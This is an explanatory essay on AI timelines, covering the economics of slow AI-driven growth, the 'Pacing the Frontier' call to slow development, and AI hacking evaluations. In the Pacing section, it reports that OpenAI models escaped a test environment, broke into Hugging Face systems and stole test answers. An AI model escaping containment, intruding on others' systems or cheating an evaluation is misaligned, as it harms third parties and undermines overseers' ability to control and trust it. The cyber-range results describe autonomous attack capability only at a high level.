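# Buying time before AI catastrophe while the economy changes slowly

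## What does it mean to buy time before AI becomes dangerous?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), buying time means giving people longer to prepare before dangerous AI systems cause a disaster. People could use that time to research how to make AI reliable, to pass laws and set up agencies, or to fix weaknesses in computer networks and public health systems that an AI, or someone misusing one, could exploit. Proposals range from waiting a few weeks between models to halting AI development worldwide. Some people would instead have governments prepare faster, without slowing AI.

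*Transformative AI* is AI that would affect the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. *Automated AI R&D* (research and development) means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems. Much of the worry about timing comes from automated AI R&D, because a company whose models do its research might improve those models far faster than its human staff could.

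### The argument in three steps

A common case for buying time runs as follows:

1. The economic gains from AI may take decades to build up.
2. A catastrophe could come suddenly, from one capable system or one act of misuse.
3. People should therefore use the years in between to prepare.

The idea's present form comes from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. Jones (2025) made most of the argument in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them, and Jones thought AI very likely to follow the same course. He also said that the catastrophic risks got less discussion than they deserved. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of lecture slides from February, Jones (2026) argued that growth could explode,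 but slowly, and that a change that takes thirty years instead of five can still be enormous. He therefore advised, "We should use the intervening years to prepare for the changes."

In an essay with the same title as the slides, Jones (2026) explained why the risks need not arrive as slowly as the gains. The gains are slowed by *weak links*, which are tasks that production cannot do without and that hold back total output when they improve slowly. Large gains require people to automate nearly all of these tasks, whereas someone can cause harm by breaking just one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman software engineering skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI could exist long before anyone has automated nursing or house-building.

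This reasoning works only if the danger leaves enough time to prepare, or if people can delay it until they have prepared. Jones's "intervening years" are the years before the economic transformation, and we can't infer from slow economic gains how many of those years will pass before the first catastrophe. If the economy were still growing at its usual 2 percent in 2035, that would be poor evidence that the world was safe. Proposals to buy time are mostly attempts to delay the danger long enough to prepare.

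Not everyone accepts that the gains will be slow. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay read it as the title of a post on the blog Conversable Economist puts it, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, whereas Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates published a statement called "We Must Act Now". According to a summary by the law firm CMS (2026), they warned of a transformation that could exceed the Industrial Revolution and unfold far more rapidly. If they are right, preparation is more urgent and there are fewer years of slow change to do it in. Each year of delay would also postpone larger benefits.

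### From a monthly risk to a probability

The danger over a period of years depends on the *hazard rate*, h, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the *cumulative hazard*, H. When H is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe, but the two differ because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the months before. Let S be the probability that no catastrophe has happened so far. In a short interval dt, S falls by h·S·dt. Solving this gives S = e^(−H), so the probability that a catastrophe has happened is 1 − e^(−H).

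Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, a figure chosen purely for easy arithmetic. Over a year,

H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12

P = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113

or about 11 percent. At the same rate for ten years H would be 1.2, and the probability about 70 percent.

Nobody has measured the hazard rate for AI, and it surely isn't constant. It might rise as models grow stronger and fall as defences improve. The formula is still useful for assessing proposed delays. A month of delay is also a month of exposure to existing models, so anyone proposing a delay has to say which part of H it would reduce.

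### Three ways to gain time

Suppose a dangerous capability will appear at date D, somebody recognises its approach at date W, and an adequate response takes R months from then. The response is ready in time if

W + R ≤ D

People can buy time in three ways. They can delay the danger by slowing the development of frontier models, which raises D. They can see it earlier through testing and reporting, which lowers W. They can also reduce R, the time they need to respond, by building institutions and strengthening defences in advance.

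Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 24, the warning comes in month 16, and the response takes a year. The response is then ready in month 28, four months late. It would be ready in time if development slowed by four months after the warning, if the danger were noticed in month 12, or if the plan took only eight months.

The three quantities also affect one another. The warning sign will often be something a frontier model does, so a pause before it appears delays both W and D without widening the gap between them, though it does help any preparations already under way. Slower progress after the sign appears widens the gap. An early warning helps little if a government has no plan, because R then includes the months it spends drawing one up.

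### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP also describes an open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in roughly a week and two human researchers achieved 23 percent in about the same time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI R&D will be fully automated by 2028. A simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, puts more than 99 percent of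 AI R&D tasks within reach of AI by 2032. It is harder to tell whether automation has already sped up progress. The research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its benchmark results as of August, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

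### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Calls to slow AI down go back at least to 2023, but they became urgent in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, explains why. In June, Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into its own codebase, and that the world had no tools to control the pace if this acceleration compounded. Then OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research prototype, which it never meant to release, had escaped from a closed test environment. The models reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

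On 28 July, soon after that disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They therefore argued that society "may need the option to buy time". But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

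*Pacing* means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. A *pause* is a temporary halt to improving them. The signatories weren't asking for either now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to back them up.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 867 of whom gave their names. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted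 that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The signatories were a small minority of employees, and nearly half came from one company whose chief executive had signed. But the count dates from the day of publication, many of the employees in the headcounts do no AI research, and not signing doesn't imply disagreement. The signatories' seniority is more informative than their number. People who run research at rival companies, and who would lose commercially from a slowdown that bound only them, agreed in public that they might need one.

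It is less clear what the signatories agreed on. The statement doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, what speed to aim for, who would decide, or how anyone would check compliance abroad. IFP found three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good response. The signatories justified none of them in detail. IFP thinks the first has empirical support, while the other two are hard to measure and rest more on qualitative argument.

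"Pacing" can also mean different things. IFP would have experts set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI R&D. Once a company crossed one, incentives would steer its compute and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or towards safety research. Even then, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, Soares suspected that ordinary readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it because it let people sign without settling whether the time to slow down had come. That is a fair defence, but it means that a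 signature is evidence that someone wants a way to slow AI development, and little evidence of when they would use it.

The statement did get attention in Washington. Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked with the White House about building the tools. On 4 August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

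### The main positions

According to the summary in Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* (2026), people who see no need for a slowdown argue that real systems have already disproven the premises of the doomsday case, and that a pause would prevent the hands-on experience needed to develop defences against misuse. Others, including IFP and many of the July signatories, want governments to start building the means to slow down and decide later whether to use them. Amodei wants to slow down now, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Those who want to halt now reason as Soares does when he compares AI to a bridge that the authorities would close immediately if experts disagreed over whether its chance of disaster was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent.

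IFP attributes part of this disagreement to different predictions of how far automation can go and how much it would speed up AI. It hopes that concrete thresholds would let the camps compromise, since people who don't expect a large speedup would expect the thresholds never to take effect. The rest of the disagreement is about what anyone could do with the extra time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are finally capable enough to be worth studying for this purpose. Soares expects human security measures to be futile once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest, and if he is right, reaching that point more slowly would help very little.

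## Why might the economic gains come slowly?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In that time people invented electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet, and none of these visibly changed the long-run rate. Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. Perhaps growth would have slowed without a steady supply of such inventions, in which case AI might only be the next one that keeps growth at 2 percent.

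In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones drew on William Baumol's older idea of "cost disease". When an industry improves quickly, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly, such as nursing or teaching, and these come to limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this idea into a model they could fit to American data.

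### How the weak-link model works

In the model, total output Y combines many tasks. Let Yᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ its importance. Then

Y^p = Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^p, where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If firms had unlimited amounts of every task but one, the remaining task would still limit output.

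The case σ = 0.5 is like a journey with two stages that each take an hour. Even if the first stage becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes an hour, so improving that stage can at most double the average speed. With a lower σ, the slow stage limits the average speed even more.

A firm switches a task from workers to machines once the machines cost no more than the workers. Because the two cost the same at that moment, the switch adds nothing to output. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Suppose a task costs $100 either way today, and the machine's cost then falls by 5 percent a year. After ten years the task costs about $60, whereas it would still cost close to $100 if the firm had kept its workers.

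Automation also speeds up research. Firms spend part of their output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Machines then become the cheaper option for more tasks, output rises, and firms can pay for more research. But Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

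### How much would free software or free thinking add?

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that these tasks now account for a share s of GDP. In a competitive market, a group's share of GDP equals its share of the sum Y^p. The tasks that become free therefore contribute s·Y^p to the sum, and all the others contribute (1 − s)·Y^p. As the amount of the free tasks goes to infinity, their contribution goes to zero, because p is negative. If nothing else changes, the new output Y′ satisfies

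Y′^p = (1 − s)·Y^p

and so

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(1/p) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the resulting gain in output for software, at 2 percent of GDP, and for cognitive labour, at either a third or a half.

| σ | Software (s = 0.02) | Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | Cognitive labour (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 4% | 125% | 300% |

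Two of Jones's figures have circulated widely, and they rest on different values of σ. His May slides say that infinite software would make us just 2 percent richer, which requires σ = 0.5. Conversable Economist reports from his essay that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which requires σ = 0.2 if cognitive labour is half of the economy's inputs. With σ = 0.2, unlimited software would add only half a percent, and with σ = 0.5, free cognitive labour would double output. A share of one third of GDP with σ = 0.3 also gives 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti use those values in their March paper but print the result as 18.

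Because the formula holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed, it also treats everyone who used to do the free tasks as idle. If those people and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be −1/(1 − σ), and with s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 output would rise by 138 percent instead of 19. The real gain would be smaller than 138 percent, since not every accountant would make a good electrician, but 19 percent is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

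Even the larger gains happen only once. Doubling output over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, but growth would then fall back unless firms went on to automate other tasks.

### Which value of σ is right?

Nobody has measured σ directly. Economists have estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour overall, and Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as an upper bound on σ, because the estimates include firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines. One literature survey they cite gives an average of 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

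They also looked at computers' share of national income. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper. It did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it isn't enough to determine whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5.

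Jones and Tonetti have lowered their value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, from 0.5 in their January slides to 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor cites 0.2 from the version discussed in a July post. Other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use higher values, between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At 0.67, free cognitive labour worth half of GDP would quadruple output.

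### How fast have firms automated so far?

Jones and Tonetti needed the past rate of automation to project it forward, but no statistical agency records it. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means firms automated about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

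Jones and Tonetti used this rate to work out how much faster machines had improved than people. In January, they put the gap at 5 percentage points a year or more. By March, they had lowered their estimate to at least 3 points, with 3.6 for private business as a whole. They also estimated that private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that additional capital and labour can't explain.

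Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT to estimate automation rates "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1. The direction of the result is plausible even without ChatGPT's estimate, since a graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays unaided than a graduate in 1950 was. But the precise rates are much less certain than the dates in the simulations might suggest.

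### Two simulated futures

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. In Jones's May figures, income per person is about 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 15 percent higher in 2060. The 2060 figure was 19 percent in the January draft and 13 percent in the March draft. In the March draft, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075.

Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation three ways: firms eventually automate every task, they leave 3 percent of tasks to people forever, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the distant future, growth explodes if firms automate everything, and sinks to about 0.5 percent a year if some tasks always need people. But the three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so we couldn't tell from decades of GDP figures which one we were on.

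Jones calls the second simulation "Moore's Law everywhere", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It assumes that machines in every industry get better as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Annual growth starts at 4.7 percent and rises to 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. By 2050 income is more than 23 times what it would have been with steady growth. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs people. Infinite income marks the point where the equations stop making sense, and isn't meant as a forecast.

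The simulation begins in 2020, but the real economy has grown much more slowly than 4.7 percent a year since then, so the simulation's dates are better read as durations. Even if machines everywhere suddenly began to improve like computers, it would take about 40 years to automate the last weak links.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly extra output feeds back into more output. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ, which they approximate from the data as

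Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve, and 3 percent is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With x = 1.7 percent and σ = 0.3, Φ is just under 1, and growth rises very slowly towards a high but finite rate. If σ is 0.5 instead, Φ is 1.3 and growth explodes, but only after more than a century. If x is 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

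In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde (2026) concluded that humanity may have time to deal with AI's existential risks, since explosive growth would take some 75 years to arrive. But the model doesn't include catastrophe, so we can't use it to estimate how much time we have.

### What businesses report in 2026

In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes at the time and about 10 percent did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent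 Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more than smaller ones, with a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) showing 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49.

AI use is growing fast, but firms have noticed little effect. Tabarrok notes that 95.7 percent of businesses in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026 said AI hadn't changed their total employment. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average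 of only an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or roughly half a percent a year.

Programming is a harder test of the weak-link idea, because AI has changed it more than almost any other work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. This is what Jones and Tonetti would expect if someone still has to decide what to build, check it and get it to users. Some of the extra code may also have been worth less than the code people wrote before.

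These figures don't rule out a large effect later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects of such a recent technology would probably take years to appear in the data. Both surveys of firms also predate the models released since the spring. In *Fortune*, however, Jason Ma quotes the view that AI is already making "a large contribution to productivity growth". The argument is that technology companies have kept cutting staff while their industries boom. That could be true of technology companies but not of the economy as a whole, which consists mostly of other industries.

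### The separate argument from slow diffusion

Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm uses a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that real organisations take far longer to adopt one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process by which people adopt those products and rearrange their work. A new model can appear within months, but organisations, laws and habits change over decades, and a better model doesn't necessarily speed them up.

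Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly after a failure like that, and so do airlines, banks and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that companies can learn many things only by using AI in the real world, where each round of trials takes time and mistakes have serious consequences.

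If they are right, gains would be slow even if σ were high, and the two delays could add up. But some organisations will adopt AI faster than others. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms, which have fewer old routines to change. The companies that build frontier models adopt their own products almost at once, so slow adoption in hospitals would do little to slow automated AI R&D.

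### The case for faster growth

Economists usually call growth *explosive* when it reaches about 30 percent a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, this is roughly ten times the historical rate and would double the world economy every two to three years. Some economists, including Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, have taken this possibility seriously because they think AI could automate both the production of goods and the research that improves it.

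*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between the two camps to their views on weak links. In the formula above, with σ = 0.2, making 90 percent of the economy free would raise output by only 78 percent, and making 99 percent free would roughly triple it, so almost all of the potential gain comes from the last 1 percent. If firms automate the remaining tasks one at a time, as they have in the past, growth stays modest for a long while. But if AI can do all of them at about the same time, σ hardly matters, because no human weak link is left.

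Bayesian Investor expects the remaining tasks to be automated at about the same time, because modern AI systems learn things that carry over from one task to another, whereas past machines each did one job. Bayesian Investor dates this change to about a decade ago, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of its effect. Bayesian Investor also predicts that by around the end of this decade, robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Jones's slower calibration implies that this won't happen until the 2040s or later, and Bayesian Investor thinks this disagreement explains nearly all of the difference between their growth forecasts.

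*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives some support to the idea that automation comes in bursts. It argues that the arrangement of tasks in a workflow affects how much firms gain by automating them, so counting the tasks AI can do may mislead. If a person has to step in between every two automated steps, a firm saves little. Once AI can do the whole run of steps, the saving may come all at once. Progress could therefore look slow for years and then surprisingly quick, though this would happen one workflow at a time, not across the whole economy at once.

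Modellers can also predict automation from compute and algorithms instead of from past automation. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, AI can perform steadily more tasks as compute grows and algorithms improve. This approach can capture a break with past trends, which Jones and Tonetti's main calibration can't do by construction. But modellers have to guess how much compute each task will need, and they have little evidence for tasks that no AI can yet do.

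Sceptics of explosive growth distrust all such extrapolation. A contributor to AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely, Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* points out that economists simplify their models for the conditions they know, and that a simplification that is harmless in those conditions may matter a great deal far outside them. This is a fair objection to a forecast of 30 percent growth, but it applies equally to a forecast that the economy of a world with human-level AI will grow at 2.5 percent in 2075.

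Physical limits are harder to dismiss. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor agrees that energy could constrain growth after 2030. Even so, the economy may grow much faster when limited by energy and land than it does when limited by a shortage of human workers.

Much therefore depends on physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution about such dates. Several of them completed a long desert course in 2005, in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but more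 than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

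## Why could catastrophic harm arrive suddenly?

An economy that still needs people to drive, nurse and rewire buildings will grow slowly, however good its software becomes. It is also easier to damage because it depends on every link in production. Jones therefore thinks that weak links may speed up the risks of AI while slowing its benefits.

The best-known example of a broken link is the failure of the rubber O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after record cold made these seals brittle and they leaked. Better engines wouldn't have saved the shuttle. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of development, as Conversable Economist recounts. Jones also gives economic examples, including the supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

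### One failure among twenty systems

Suppose a country relies on 20 systems, among them its payment network, its electricity grid and its hospitals' computers, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. If attackers using AI raised the chance for each system to 5 percent, the total would be 64 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances for real systems.

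Now suppose that production stops unless all 20 systems work. Making one of them perfectly reliable would raise the chance that they all work from 81.8 to 82.6 percent, while destroying it would cut the chance to zero. Anyone trying to raise output therefore has to improve nearly every system, but an attacker can stop production by destroying only the weakest one.

Real systems are full of weaknesses that their owners have put off fixing. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought the danger came less from new kinds of attack than from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

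The assumption of independence matters because many organisations run the same operating systems and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. Shared software can make failures rarer but much larger. If all 20 systems shared one flaw and nothing else could go wrong, the chance of any failure might drop back to 1 percent, but that failure would take down all 20 at once.

Most single failures aren't catastrophes. Cities get through blackouts because engineers restore the power, and shops can take cash when card payments fail. Jones's argument holds only if some link is both easy to break and hard to replace.

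### Attackers have weak links too

A plot to cause mass harm is also a chain of tasks. Someone who wants to use a biological weapon needs laboratory skill, materials, equipment and a way to spread the result, all without getting caught. According to Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, these physical obstacles help explain why biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are common. Biological weapons may be the most worrying of the three because many people could get the materials and equipment, so a lack of knowledge is a larger part of what stops them. IFP cites research in which AI models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures.

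Suppose a plot has eight steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the plot has a 0.4 percent chance (0.5^8). If each step's chance rises to 90 percent, the plot's chance rises to 43 percent. The last column of the table shows the plot's chance if AI helps with seven of the steps and the eighth still has only a 10 percent chance of success.

| Chance of success per step | All eight steps improve | One step stays at 10 percent |
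|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 70% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 43% | 5% |
| 99% | 92% | 9% |

In the middle column, the plot becomes 110 times as likely to succeed between the first row and the 90 percent row, even though the chance per step less than doubles. Someone who judged the danger by counting successful attacks would see almost no danger for a long time, and then a great deal. This example is also an illustration, since real plots don't have eight equally hard steps, and a planner who fails at one may find a way around it.

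The last column applies Jones's weak-link argument to the attackers. However good AI becomes at the other seven steps, the plot never succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. If the remaining obstacle is physical, such as getting a controlled material, better software may hardly affect it. Whether risk jumps therefore depends on whether AI helps with every step or only some.

How suddenly harm arrives also depends on how easily an attacker can retry a failed step. Suppose a plot has eight steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50 percent chance of working. Allowing three independent attempts per step raises the chance of completing each step to 87.5 percent, and the chance of completing the whole plot from 0.4 to 34 percent, without any gain in skill. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own using software tools, can retry a failed computer command in seconds.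 A failed laboratory step uses up materials and time, and may alert the police. A sudden jump in the chance of success is therefore more likely to appear first in hacking than in biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that harmful uses of AI also face obstacles. A convincing fraudulent email written by AI still has to get past a spam filter, and software companies can use AI to find their own flaws before criminals do. They also expect organisations to withhold important powers from an AI system until it has proved reliable in less important work. On this view, an AI can have dangerous abilities without yet having the power to use them. The argument is persuasive where someone has to grant that power, as when a hospital decides whether to let an AI prescribe drugs. It is less reassuring about hacking, because hackers gain access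 without permission.

### How hacking ability changed between April and December 2026

The AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, the institute reported in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks.

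A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones twice as often and was the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network called Zero Energy, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

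| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
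| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts |

The spring results look like the eight-step example. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at 96.3 percent of steps, and one that finished 6 times in 10 at 98.4 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete takeovers. The steps aren't equally hard, and ten attempts is a small sample, but small gains in reliability at each step do make long attacks much more likely to succeed.

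The institute worked on the Zero Energy cyber range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many of the recommended defences and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a route for a model to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

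The institute also agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

Another set of tests shows a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, in which models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. These gains are large, but much smaller than the change from no takeovers to a takeover in every completed run. Part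 of the difference arises because a complete takeover is scored pass or fail, so a model can improve for months without passing and then start passing every time.

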